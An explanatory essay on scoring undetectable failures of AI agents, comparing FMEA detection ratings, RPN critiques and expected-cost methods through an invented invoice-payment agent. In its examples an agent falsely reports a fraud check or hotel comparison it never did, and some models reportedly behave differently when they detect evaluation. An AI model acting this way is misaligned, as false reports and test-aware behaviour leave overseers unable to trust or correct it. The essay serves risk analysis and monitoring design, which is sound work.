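# How undetectable failure modes should enter risk scores for AI agents

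## Risk scores and failures that go unnoticed

A risk score is a number or grade that an organisation assigns to a possible failure to compare it with others and decide how to respond. Engineers have scored failures in weapons, spacecraft and cars for decades, and they now apply the same methods to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps with limited human supervision. It might book travel, pay a company's bills or edit its code.

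Most risk scores combine how bad a failure would be with how often it happens. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which combines only the probability of harm and its severity. Other schemes add how hard the failure is to notice. An unnoticed failure seems worse than one that sets off an alarm, but it isn't obvious how much worse, or why, and the answer changes which failures rank highest.

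### What a score is for

The simplest use of a risk score is to rank work. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system for the findings of monitors that watch an auditing agent. The researchers graded findings by severity, probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects and for how long). The triage system sent 10,210 lower-grade findings to automated tracking and 243 critical ones to people. This saved a lot of reading, but a ranking can only sort what the monitors have found. The researchers had also planted errors in the test documents, and the monitors' output on those documents looked the same as on clean ones. They think defects in how the parts of the early-stage system worked together masked the signal.

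Organisations can also use a risk score to limit what an agent may do. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, advises them to look first at the scope of an agent's actions, whether those actions can be reversed, and how autonomously the agent works. They can then restrict its access to tools and outside systems. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, recommend that companies use risk to decide where to monitor heavily. They think companies now base that choice on engineering budgets.

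Developers must also decide whether to deploy an agent at all. *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a US Department of Defense standard for military equipment, gives first priority to eliminating catastrophic and critical failures. If engineers cannot eliminate such a failure or reduce it to a level the buyer accepts, they must give the buyer alternative controls and recommendations. For an AI agent, the comparable choice is whether to release it, release it with fewer permissions, or hold it back.

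### Failure modes and their ratings

The military standard belongs to a family of methods called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list a system's failure modes and rate each one. A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, such as paying the same invoice twice, rather than a general fault such as unreliability.

A Department of Defense standard defines a failure mode as the manner in which someone observes a failure. That definition fits poorly with failures that nobody observes. The standard uses a separate term, "undetectable failure", for a failure that the analyst postulates but that no detection method would reveal to the operator. The standard excludes software, so applying its ideas to AI agents extends them beyond their original scope.

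In the common form of FMEA, analysts give each failure mode three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the consequences are; under the military standard, analysts judge this by the worst potential outcome. Occurrence (O) is how likely the failure is to happen. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a generic procedure in which detection (D) is how difficult it is to detect the failure or its cause. Analysts then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. In a method derived from FMEA, Boston and colleagues replace the detection rating with exposure.

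### Three points of detection

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, explains why developers can't rely only on tests before release to find failure modes. Most of these tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. An AI model can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so one clean test run doesn't guarantee another. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in deployment.

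*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), a Partnership on AI report by authors from universities, companies and civil society, covers monitoring during operation. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. According to the report, how robust this monitoring should be depends on the stakes, the reversibility of the agent's actions, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do, such as keep a memory between sessions or choose its own tools. Scheduling meetings is low-stakes, while handling sensitive financial data is high-stakes. The report lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible. Because no single control catches everything, it recommends checks before an action, during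 it, and across the steps of a longer task.

This framework treats detection as a response to risk, so higher stakes call for more detection, whereas FMEA counts poor detection as part of the risk. The two are compatible, but a team that uses both has to score the agent again once the monitors are in place.

Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can add expenses comparable to those of deploying the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor either overwhelms people with warnings or misses critical failures. Srikumar and Nguyen wrote in July 2026 that no mature infrastructure yet existed for monitoring agents at the scale at which companies deploy them. Part of the problem is that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the logs a monitor would need, according to another Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*. Srikumar and Nguyen report, however,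 that the AI company Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its real-time filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and reserving the more intensive analysis for what looked risky.

Failing that, someone discovers the failure after the harm, such as when a supplier complains or an auditor reconciles the accounts. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats after-the-fact auditing as an oversight practice separate from real-time monitoring. Such auditing can matter a lot. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent system that Wu designed and runs. A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of them, while thousands of automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents. This is one system with an unusually attentive owner, so the percentage may not apply to others.

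Detection affects different parts of a risk score depending on when it happens. Tests before release make a failure rarer, because developers fix what they find. Monitoring stops individual failures in progress. Discovering a failure afterwards is too late to stop it, but can prevent further repeats.

### Loud, silent and deceptive failures

A loud failure is easy to notice. For example, an AI travel agent tries to book a flight, the airline's site returns an error message, and the agent stops and passes the message on.

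A silent failure produces normal-looking output and raises no alarm, even though the agent conceals nothing. For example, the same travel agent reads "6/5" as 5 June when the customer meant 6 May, books the wrong day, and sends a normal confirmation. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines a related category for chatbot conversations, in which a failure is invisible if the user does not catch it. The user may even thank the AI. Under that definition, the same wrong answer can be visible to an expert and invisible to a beginner, whereas "silent" describes the output regardless of who reads it.

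A failure is deceptive if the agent misreports it, hides it, or commits it only where it expects nobody to observe it. For example, an AI travel agent asked to compare the cancellation terms of three hotels might open only one hotel's page and report that it compared all three.

The line between silent and deceptive failures is not always sharp. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug filled a cache with error messages instead of the notes a language model was supposed to use. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. The output was false and very convincing, but the failure still counts as silent here because the output misdescribed the world and did not cover up anything the model had done. An agent can also misdescribe its own work by mistake, and from outside that may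 look exactly like concealment. The distinction is still worth keeping, because an agent that hides its failures affects its own chance of being found out, while the travel agent's date error is equally easy to find whether or not anyone is watching.

### Detection probability and false alarms

The detection probability, d, is the share of failures of one kind that someone or something catches before they do harm. If a monitor stops 60 of every 100 wrong payments, d is 0.6. It should be paired with the false alarm rate, the share of correct actions that the monitor flags as failures, because a monitor that flags everything has a d of 1 but is useless. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%, but they also raised false alarms in 26.8% of trials where the tool had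 worked.

The rating D goes up as a failure becomes harder to detect, while the probability d goes down. They are easy to confuse because people call both "detection". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to an AI system that deceives its human reviewers, and rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but non-zero, and detection as "Extremely Low". The last entry is meant as a probability, so the reviewers are very unlikely to detect the deception. Someone who read it as a low D would conclude that the deception is easy to detect.

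### The invoice agent

A single example makes it easier to compare ways of scoring. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay 10,000 invoices a month. The agent reads each invoice, runs a fraud check, and sends the payment. It has three failure modes:

| Failure mode | Kind | Cases per month | d | Harm per uncaught case | S | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a payment after a tool error | Loud | 100 | 0.9 | $200 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
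| Reads the wrong amount and pays it | Silent | 20 | 0.6 | $1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reports a fraud check that it did not make | Deceptive | 1 (assumed) | 0.05 (assumed) | $50,000 | 9 | 2 | 10 |

All of these figures are invented to show how different scoring rules treat the same facts. Two entries in the last row are guesses even within the example, because the company has never measured how often the agent skips a fraud check or how often anyone would catch it. The $50,000 is a flat charge for each skipped check that goes unnoticed.

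The table leaves out the monitor's false alarm rate, which also matters. If each failure affects a different invoice, the agent handles 9,879 invoices correctly each month. A monitor that wrongly flagged just 1% of them would produce about 99 false alarms while catching 12 wrong amounts. Reviewers who face that ratio every month may start to dismiss warnings without checking them, and d would then fall even if the software stayed the same. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar problem in computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones.

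### Why low detectability matters

Missing a failure can matter because nothing then stops it. With a detection rate d of 0.6, the monitor blocks 12 of the 20 wrong amounts, and eight payments leave the account. If d were 0.9, only two would leave. This effect applies case by case, and anyone who knows the failure frequency and d can calculate it.

Low detectability can also let a failure last longer. A latent failure is a fault that has already occurred and persists until someone finds it or it does harm. If the agent misreads one supplier's invoice template, it will pay that supplier the wrong amount every month until somebody notices. The failures in Wu's study went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and finding a failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. A second failure can also occur while the first remains undetected. The Department of Defense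 normally has analysts treat each failure as the only one in the system, but when a failure is non-detectable, they must also ask what a second failure would do in combination with it. The missing fraud check fits this rule well, since money is lost when a fraudulent invoice arrives and goes unchecked.

The remaining effect is that nobody knows how often the failure happens. The company sees only the 12 wrong amounts it catches, and it can calculate the total of 20 (12 divided by 0.6) only if it already knows d. The frequency of skipped fraud checks is much harder to estimate. With one skipped check a month and a d of 0.05, the company would catch the agent about once in 20 months. Even if the agent skipped ten checks a month, the chance of catching none of them in a given month would be about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power), assuming each has the same independent chance of discovery. An empty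 incident log is therefore weak evidence for an occurrence rating of 2. Collections of real incidents have the same gap. Wu's contains only failures that someone eventually noticed, and a participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

These effects are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Requiring a second system to confirm the amount before payment would raise d. A monthly audit of paid invoices would not change d, because the money would already be gone, but it would end repeated errors sooner and help the company count them more accurately. A one-off audit of a random sample from last year might prevent no errors but still show that the occurrence rating was far too low. An analyst who writes D = 10 beside the omitted fraud check could mean any of these effects.

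## The detection rating in FMEA and its critics

The missing fraud check's D rating of 10 should come from a table that describes each rating from 1 to 10 in words. Several such tables exist, and they rate different kinds of detection, so the same failure can get a 3 on one and a 10 on another.

### How a team assigns D

An FMEA team first names the control that should reveal the failure, such as a test, an inspection or an alarm. In current car-industry practice, as described in *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach* (Rowzee, 2020), the team then judges how capable the control is of revealing the failure or its cause, and how early in development or production it would do so. The team picks the detection rating whose description fits best. Controls that prevent the failure, such as design rules, count towards the occurrence rating instead, as does the failure's past record.

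Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, reproduce a 1995 table that bases the detection rating, D, mostly on how early in development a failure mode can be detected. D is 1 if proven detection methods exist while the product is still a concept, 3 for simulation early in the design, 5 for tests on preproduction components and 8 for durability tests on the assembled product. A 9 means that only unproven or unreliable techniques exist, and a 10 means that no techniques are known.

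Under this table, a durability test that exposed every faulty design would still get an 8, because it comes late. That makes sense for a manufacturer, who pays more to fix a fault after buying the production tools. But it means that a test can have both a high D and a high detection probability d, and that no formula converts one into the other.

The same article reprints a worksheet for a vehicle's cooling fan. One failure mode is vibration, which happens if the fan's centre of gravity lies off its axis. The verification column lists design features that keep the fan light and balanced, along with vibration tests on vehicles. Severity and occurrence are both rated 5 and D is 4, so the RPN is 100. Only the tests detect anything, while the design features prevent the imbalance, so the D rating mixes two kinds of control.

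A correction to the car industry's current handbook shows that the detection rating (D) also mixes how late a test comes with how well proven it is. The first printing gave a D of 7 to a proven test run so late that a failed result could delay production. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2020), which publishes the handbook with its German counterpart, changed the description to a new, unproven test run early enough that the production tools could still be changed. A team would fix a late test differently from an unproven one.

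### From weapons to cars

Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, traces FMEA to a US military procedure of 1949, which the government updated in 1980. He presents the RPN as part of this classic method, but the Department of Defense's 1980 version doesn't score detection. Analysts using it rank each failure by severity and probability of occurrence. The four severity categories run from death or the loss of a weapon system down to unscheduled repairs.

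In the military analysis, analysts still record how an operator would discover each failure. For the most critical items, they also record whether anyone could detect the failure of a backup. Engineers can use this information to add a warning or a second check, but it doesn't affect how failures are ranked.

The product of three ratings became standard in the car industry. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), a critique by the engineer John Bowles, calls it an integral part of the automobile version of the method. AIAG (2008) published an FMEA manual under the copyright of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, while the German industry association, the VDA, had its own. VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), a presentation by the VDA's quality management centre, says that suppliers to both American and German carmakers had to assess their products differently for each, because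 the severity, occurrence and detection tables differed.

The two associations merged their manuals into a joint handbook in 2019. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), the handbook revised all three rating tables and replaced the RPN with Action Priority tables, which a later section explains. The RPN remained in use, however. Richard Harpster, whose company sells FMEA software, commented under Rowzee's article in June 2020 that only one of the three big Detroit carmakers had issued requirements for the new handbook, and that this carmaker still preferred suppliers to use the older manual.

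### Before release, before shipment and in use

The merged handbook has separate detection tables for separate kinds of analysis. VDA QMC presented them in a non-binding draft:

| Analysis | When the control works | Rating of 10 | Rating of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design FMEA | Before the design goes to production | No test exists, or the test cannot reveal the failure | Engineers have already validated a way to detect the cause |
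| Process FMEA | Before the product ships | Nobody has established or knows of a test or inspection method | The shape of the part or the tooling makes the defect impossible |
| FMEA-MSR | While the customer uses the product | Nothing detects the failure, or detection comes too late | The system always detects the failure and responds in time |

FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response) was introduced in 2019. Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* explains that it supplements the design analysis and replaces two of the three ratings, occurrence with frequency (F) and detection with monitoring (M). It applies only to designs that include some monitoring and response. SAE International (2021), the engineering society behind the main US standard for FMEA in cars, later added a version with the same two ratings.

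The handbook defines "too late" by the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time a fault can persist before something hazardous happens if no safety mechanism acts. If the monitoring and the response do not both happen within that interval, AIAG prescribes an M of 10, the same rating as for no monitoring.

These tables can give very different ratings for the same AI agent. Suppose the invoice company had no monitor, but had tested its agent before release on thousands of old invoices, with a method that had reliably exposed misread amounts in a similar product. The design table would give a D of about 3. The process table would give a 10, because there was no check before payment. M would also be 10, even if an auditor found every wrong payment at the end of the month, because the deadline for M is when the money leaves the account.

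The ratings in the invoice example are closest to M, because d counts the failures that someone or something stops before they do harm. A D rating taken from a design review would measure something different. A good test record is also weaker evidence for an agent than for a brake hose, because some AI models can recognise a test.

### What D does to the ranking

The dropped payment has an RPN of 3 × 7 × 2 = 42, the wrong amount 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the missing fraud check 9 × 2 × 10 = 180. Without the detection rating, the products of severity and occurrence would be 21, 25 and 18, and the missing fraud check would rank last instead of first.

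It also depends on the occurrence rating, which is a guess. A rating of 1 would be about as easy to defend as a 2, but it would lower the RPN to 90 and put the wrong amount in first place. A rating of 3 would raise the RPN to 270.

The detection ratings also depend somewhat on judgment. Someone catches an estimated 5% of skipped checks, so a strict reader might choose a 9, the draft monitoring table's rating for failures that the system can "almost never" detect. That would make the RPN 162. For the wrong amount, the same table gives a 6 if the system or a person detects the failure in "many" operating conditions, a 5 for "very many" and a 4 for "most". A monitor that stops 60% of wrong amounts could reasonably get any of these ratings, so the RPN could range from 100 to 150.

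### Multiplying rankings

In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Wheeler (2011) objects to multiplying the three ratings and calls the product of three rankings "nonsense squared". The ratings are on ordinal scales, which put failures in order without fixing the distances between them, so the step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Multiplication requires a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as money or weight.

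Suppose the detection table were worded so that the invoice agent's wrong amount got a D rating of 8 instead of 5. The three D ratings would then be 2, 8 and 10, in the same order as before, and order is the only information an ordinal scale gives. But the wrong amount would now have an RPN of 200 and rank above the fraud check, so the ranking depends on the spacing between ratings, which nobody has measured.

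One reader commented on Wheeler's article that the inch was once an arbitrary convention too, and that FMEA works if teams define their terms and use them consistently. Consistency would help two teams compare their ratings, but it would not establish the distance between one rating and the next. Every inch is the same length, and there is no comparable evidence that the steps of D are equal.

Wheeler would keep the three ratings but stop multiplying them. He suggests rating each factor from 1 to 5, writing the ratings as a three-digit code with severity first, occurrence second and detection last, and sorting failures by that code. If the company halved its ratings and rounded up, the fraud check would be 515, the wrong amount 333 and the dropped payment 241. The fraud check would still rank first, but now because of its severity. Detection only affects the order of failures with the same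 severity and occurrence ratings, so a code like this nearly removes detectability from the ranking.

Another reader pointed out that, on a ten-point scale, such a strict order ranks 811 above 799. The 811 is a serious failure that hardly ever happens and is almost always caught by the controls, while the 799 is slightly less serious but happens very often and almost always escapes them. Most people would probably want to work on the 799 first.

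Franceschini and Galetto offer a different way to respect the ordinal scales. The team first assigns each of the three factors an importance I from 1 to 10. For each factor, the method takes the higher of two numbers: the rating r itself, or 11 − I. The failure's score is the lowest of the three results:

score = min over the three factors of max(11 − I, r)

A factor of low importance gets a high number whatever its rating, so it rarely determines the minimum. The method compares positions on a scale and never multiplies them, but it assumes that a given level means the same degree of danger on all three scales.

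If all three factors have an importance of 10, a failure's score is its lowest rating. The wrong amount scores 5, and the dropped payment and the fraud check each score 2. The fraud check scores low because the company believes this failure is rare. If the company lowers the importance of occurrence to 5, perhaps because it doesn't trust its estimates, the fraud check scores 6 and returns to first place. In the article's cooling-fan example, a motor burnout ranks third of four failures by RPN, but it ranks first when detection has the highest importance and severity the lowest.

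With this method, the team must state how much detectability matters, and their choice can change the result completely. The RPN sets this weight implicitly, since doubling D has exactly the same effect on the score as doubling severity.

### Gaps and ties

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values can occur, which leaves about 88% of the range empty. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) summarises Bowles's account of the problems this causes. No value falls between 900 and 1,000, for instance, and RPNs of 60 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of ratings.

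Failure modes with little in common can get the same score. In Flaig's example, ratings of (10, 1, 9) and (1, 10, 9) for severity, occurrence and detection both produce 90, although the first describes a disaster that almost never happens and the second a trivial problem that happens constantly. Wheeler compares combinations that make 360. One is a safety hazard that affects about one vehicle in three and that engineers have a fairly good chance of catching during design. Another is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch at that stage, so its worse detection rating fully offsets its lower severity.

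The fraud check's score of 180 is also what an equally severe failure would get (9 × 10 × 2) if it happened almost constantly but the monitor nearly always stopped it. Whether that would be better or worse than a rare failure that nobody sees depends on the actual frequencies and catch rates, which can't be recovered from the ratings.

A one-point change in a rating can also have very different effects on the RPN. Severity, occurrence and detection ratings of (3, 8, 8) and (8, 3, 8) both give 192, but adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216. For the fraud check, one point of detection changes the RPN by 18 and one point of occurrence changes it by 90, so a team that wants a reliable RPN should spend its time on the occurrence rating, for which it has the least evidence.

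A commenter on Wheeler's article replied that teams avoid very high and very low ratings, and that most real scores therefore fall in a fairly narrow band. This makes the gaps near 1,000 less important, but it doesn't help with ties, which are if anything more likely when scores bunch together.

Flaig thinks the score should be divided by 11 − D instead of multiplied by D, which makes it S × O / (11 − D). When a new control lowers D from 10 to 5, the RPN halves, while Flaig's score falls to a sixth of its previous value. The fraud check scores 18, the wrong amount about 4.2 and the dropped payment about 2.3. The order is the same as with the RPN, but the ratio of the fraud check's score to the wrong amount's rises from 1.4 to 4.3. Since 11 − D is as ordinal as D, there is no more reason to believe the second ratio than the first. Flaig also replaces severity and occurrence with a cost and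 a probability. The next section applies that approach and uses real quantities for detection as well.

### When detection shapes the occurrence rating

For unnoticed failures, Flaig's most important criticism is that the three factors are not independent. A deep scratch is easier to detect than a light one, so severity affects detection. More problematically, people estimate how often a failure happens from the cases they have found, so weak detection produces a low occurrence rating.

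Dependence between ratings doesn't necessarily make their product wrong. If each rating were right for the failure in question, it wouldn't matter that severe scratches tend to be visible. The problem is that poor detection raises D but can also make the estimate of O too low, which offsets the increase. Suppose the agent skips ten fraud checks a month, and the company rates occurrence 2 and detection 10, for an RPN of 180. If the company then installed a log that recorded every check, it would discover the true number and might raise occurrence to 4. With that rating and the old D of 10, the RPN should have been 360.

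The automotive tables contain a partial remedy. In the draft that VDA QMC presented, an occurrence or frequency rating of 10 covers both extremely common failures and those whose frequency nobody can determine. Under that rule the fraud check would get 9 × 10 × 10 = 900, and the company could no longer treat its empty incident log as good news. But the rating doesn't distinguish an unknown frequency from a very high one. A reader of Flaig's article had seen teams facing a new system give high occurrence ratings because they lacked experience with it, so high risk appeared everywhere and the analysis stopped being useful for setting priorities. Analyses of new AI agents would be especially prone to this problem.

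Prevention and detection also overlap. Flaig divides detection into control, which stops a failure from arising, and containment, which stops it from reaching the customer. He thinks many teams take "detection" to mean only inspections. Another reader objected that anything that prevents a failure should change the occurrence rating, since it leaves nothing to detect. The draft process tables support this objection, because a team could use them to count the same tooling twice. Tooling that makes a defect physically impossible earns a 1 for detection, and a proven preventive control that eliminates the cause earns a 1 for occurrence.

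In his comments on the new handbook, Harpster argues that detection controls should feed into the occurrence rating, so that severity and occurrence alone define the remaining risk. This is close to the old military ranking. His approach suits tests before release, because engineers fix what the tests find and the failure becomes rarer. AIAG's corrections to the handbook already allow for this by noting that occurrence can drop after validation. The approach suits a monitor in operation less well. The invoice agent misreads 20 amounts a month even if the monitor stops 12 of them, and a company that recorded only the eight uncaught cases under "occurrence" would no longer see how unreliable its agent is.

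### A test in two hospitals

Shebl and colleagues tested how well FMEA ratings match other evidence. In 2009 they recruited two teams from two large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Each team separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then compared the results with observations on the wards, the opinions of other staff, and three years of incident reports.

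The teams described the steps of the process accurately, but they left some failure modes off their worksheets, and a D rating can't account for a failure mode that isn't listed. Of the 22 incident reports that met the study's criteria, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. In the remaining two, someone had prescribed the wrong route for the drug.

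The teams' probability and severity scores also did not match the incident reports, and the researchers found no significant correlation for either rating. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who filed the reports mostly expected similar incidents about once a year. The only failure that a team scored 9 for probability, meaning once every three or four days, appeared in the incident database as "rare". Most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7, on a scale where 8 meant major injury, but the database contained only incidents that caused minor harm or none.

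They suggest that the teams imagined the worst effects a failure might have, while the reporters had seen what actually happened to the patient. The difference in probability may also have arisen because the database missed most of the failures, since twenty-two usable reports in three years is very few for two large hospitals. The comparison cannot show whether the database missed failures or the teams were too pessimistic.

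The study did not compare the detectability scores with the reports. It probably could not have, because a list of detected incidents doesn't show how many went undetected. Checking D requires another source, such as planted errors or a full review of a random sample.

The researchers also gathered a little evidence on how far people disagree about scores. They asked 56 other professionals to comment on the finished analyses, and three replied, all senior doctors. One was content, another questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales, and the third pointed out important omissions, such as checking for allergies, and thought that some failures deserved a much higher priority. Three responses are too few to establish how often qualified people disagree, but the third doctor's reply shows that an expert from the same organisation can disagree with a finished ranking.

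### The case for keeping the RPN

People who defend the RPN usually defend the discussion it prompts rather than its arithmetic. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* page emphasises that the important thing is for a team to discuss the design, any changes in how people use it, and the resulting risk of failure. On this view, arguing over whether D is 5 or 6 is useful because it makes the team think about how anyone would notice the failure. Even Wheeler wrote in reply to his readers that going through an FMEA before production can turn up something everyone has overlooked, and that it is better than doing nothing.

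The discussion is useful for silent failures because someone at the invoice company has to ask how anyone would find out that the agent had skipped a fraud check. Learning that nobody would is useful whatever rating the team assigns. But organisations also use RPNs to choose what to fix first, and for that purpose the arithmetic matters.

Other defenders point out that teams should never rely on the RPN alone for the most severe failures. One of Wheeler's readers recalled from books on FMEA that teams should act on any danger to life, however low the occurrence and detection ratings, and described the RPN as an aid to engineering judgment. Another sorted failures into three classes by severity (9 to 10, 4 to 8, and 1 to 3) and used the RPN only within each class. Franceschini and Galetto describe a similar policy, under which a team might analyse every failure with a severity above 9 or an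 RPN above 500.

These rules protect against the worst ties, such as Wheeler's hazard and his cosmetic flaw, but do less for hidden failures of medium severity. In the invoice example, each failure falls into a different severity class, so neither the RPN nor D would have any effect. Under the policy with thresholds of 9 and 500, the company would analyse none of the three, because the fraud check has a severity of exactly 9 and an RPN of 180. Even if a wrong amount with a severity of 5 were completely undetectable and happened all the time, its RPN would only just reach 500.

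### FMEA for AI systems

Recent adaptations of FMEA to AI treat detection in different ways. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues keep the standard detection rating, along with the standard columns for severity, occurrence and RPN. Several of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles. Their 2025 method treats the making of a machine-learning model as a production process with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and lists ways in which each step can fail.

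This analysis covers how developers build a model, so its D concerns flaws in the development process. If the invoice agent misreads an unusual template, the cause might be that nobody collected examples of such templates, and D would rate the chance of noticing that gap in the data. Some of the listed failures are themselves failures of detection, such as poor monitoring that can let a deployed model's performance degrade unnoticed, or a lack of feedback that can hide gradual drift. Poor detection therefore has its own row, where a team can assign someone to fix it, as well as a rating in the other rows. Schmitt and colleagues say that future work still has to show the benefits on a real example.

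In *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, Ranjith (2026), who works at the drug company Sanofi, keeps the detection rating (D) but says that AI typically scores between 6 and 10. Ranjith warns that AI failures are often silent. In one of the article's scenarios, a model's performance slips from 94% to 87% over six months without triggering an alert. Ranjith advises teams to base D on real-time monitoring, feedback from clinicians, and fallback logic, such as sending low-confidence predictions to a person.

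The advice to look at monitoring in use is sound, and it brings D close to the M of the car handbook. The range of 6 to 10 is less helpful, and the article gives no data for it. If the invoice company raised every D to at least 6, the three RPNs would be 126, 150 and 180. The highest would be less than one and a half times the lowest, down from more than four times. A team that treats all AI failures as hard to detect will rank them above comparable hardware faults, but it will struggle to tell obvious AI failures from silent ones.

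Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, omit the detection rating, along with the other 1-to-10 ratings and the RPN. Their AI-FMEA lists 12 failure modes and gives typical causes, engineering controls, and signals that might reveal each one. The signals for unsafe actions include attempts to make a destructive call or to reach credentials outside the task, and those for overconfidence include high-confidence errors.

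Their simple measure of safety risk multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity, with no term for detection. They measure detection separately, using the number of severe actions monitoring missed, the time it takes to detect and contain a failure, and the share of unsafe actions the system blocks before they affect anything outside it. Military practice in 1980 similarly kept detection out of the ranking.

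For the invoice agent, a list of signals may be more useful than a detection rating of 10. The list from Pan and colleagues includes a mismatch between an agent's plan and what it executed. The company could similarly compare each fraud check the agent reports with the record of the tools it called. If the record contains no call to the fraud service, someone can hold the payment. The comparison needs a log that the agent cannot alter, and the company would still have to decide whether to build the comparison or fix the wrong amounts first.

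## Multiplying real quantities: expected uncaught loss and time undetected

To choose between checking the fraud log and fixing the wrong amounts, the company could estimate how much money each failure loses. It makes sense to multiply counts, shares and dollars, but not 1-to-10 ratings.

Let f be the number of failures of one kind in a month. The company catches a share d of them in time, which leaves f × (1 − d). If each uncaught failure does h dollars of harm on average, then

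expected uncaught loss = f × (1 − d) × h

The expected uncaught loss per month is 100 × 0.1 × $200 = $2,000 for the dropped payments, 20 × 0.4 × $1,000 = $8,000 for the wrong amounts, and 1 × 0.95 × $50,000 = $47,500 for the skipped fraud checks. The RPN ranks the three in the same order, but the RPN for the skipped fraud checks is less than one and a half times that for the wrong amounts, while the expected loss is almost six times as large.

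These are long-run averages. The wrong amounts will cost roughly $8,000 in most months, but the skipped checks may cost nothing for a long time and then a great deal at once. A small company might worry about the skipped checks more than their average loss suggests, and the formula has no term for that.

### Expected cost by scenario

*Modelling Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Gilchrist, 1993) proposed replacing the RPN with expected cost. *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Brennan, 2017) gives the formula as the cost of a failure multiplied by the number of units, the probability of failure, and the probability that the failure reaches the customer. For 10,000 invoices, each with a 0.2% chance of a wrong amount, a 40% chance that an error gets past the monitor, and a cost of $1,000 per error, the expected cost is again $8,000.

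In 2004, Kmenta and Ishii, in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, applied the idea to whole failure scenarios. A scenario is a chain of events that runs from a cause, through any intermediate effects, to an end effect. Analysts estimate the probability p and the cost c of each chain and add up the products:

total expected cost = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ

Brennan reproduces an example from Kmenta's earlier work in which six causes and two end effects of brake failure make twelve scenarios. Detection needs no separate factor, because engineers finding a fault in a prototype and a driver finding it on the road are two scenarios with different probabilities and costs. Kmenta and Ishii also object that conventional FMEA uses a separate analysis for each level of a system and each phase of its life, which makes it hard to combine information about related risks. Unlike RPNs,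 costs in dollars can be added across analyses.

Writing out the scenario would also test the invoice agent's $50,000 charge for a skipped fraud check. The charge is for a scenario in which the agent skips the check, the invoice is fraudulent, and the company pays it and never gets the money back. If one in 20 unchecked invoices were fraudulent, the average fraud would have to cost $1 million to justify the charge. Somebody would probably question that figure, but a severity rating of 9 wouldn't lead them to ask.

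*A new method for failure modes and effects analysis* (Xie, 2013) gives successful and unsuccessful detection separate branches. Xie thinks Kmenta treated detection as constant. In Xie's example, a car has a 10% chance of an oil leak. The warning light comes on in 97% of leaks, and the driver notices it 95% of the time. A driver who notices it almost always stops, which costs $500. A driver who gets no warning or misses it usually keeps driving until the engine breaks down, which costs $3,000. The expected cost is about $46 for leaks the driver notices, $14 for missed warnings and $9 for leaks without a warning, for a total of about $68 (the parts add up to $69 because of rounding).

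The leaks the driver notices make up two thirds of the total expense, even though each costs only a sixth as much as a breakdown. A score that counted only uncaught failures would leave out most of the expense.

### The cost of catching failures

The invoice company can add this expense as f × d × c, where c is the cost of dealing with one caught failure. Suppose c is $20 of staff time. The 90 caught dropped payments then add $1,800 a month, which nearly doubles the cost of that failure to $3,800. The 12 caught wrong amounts add only $240, and the fraud check adds $1.

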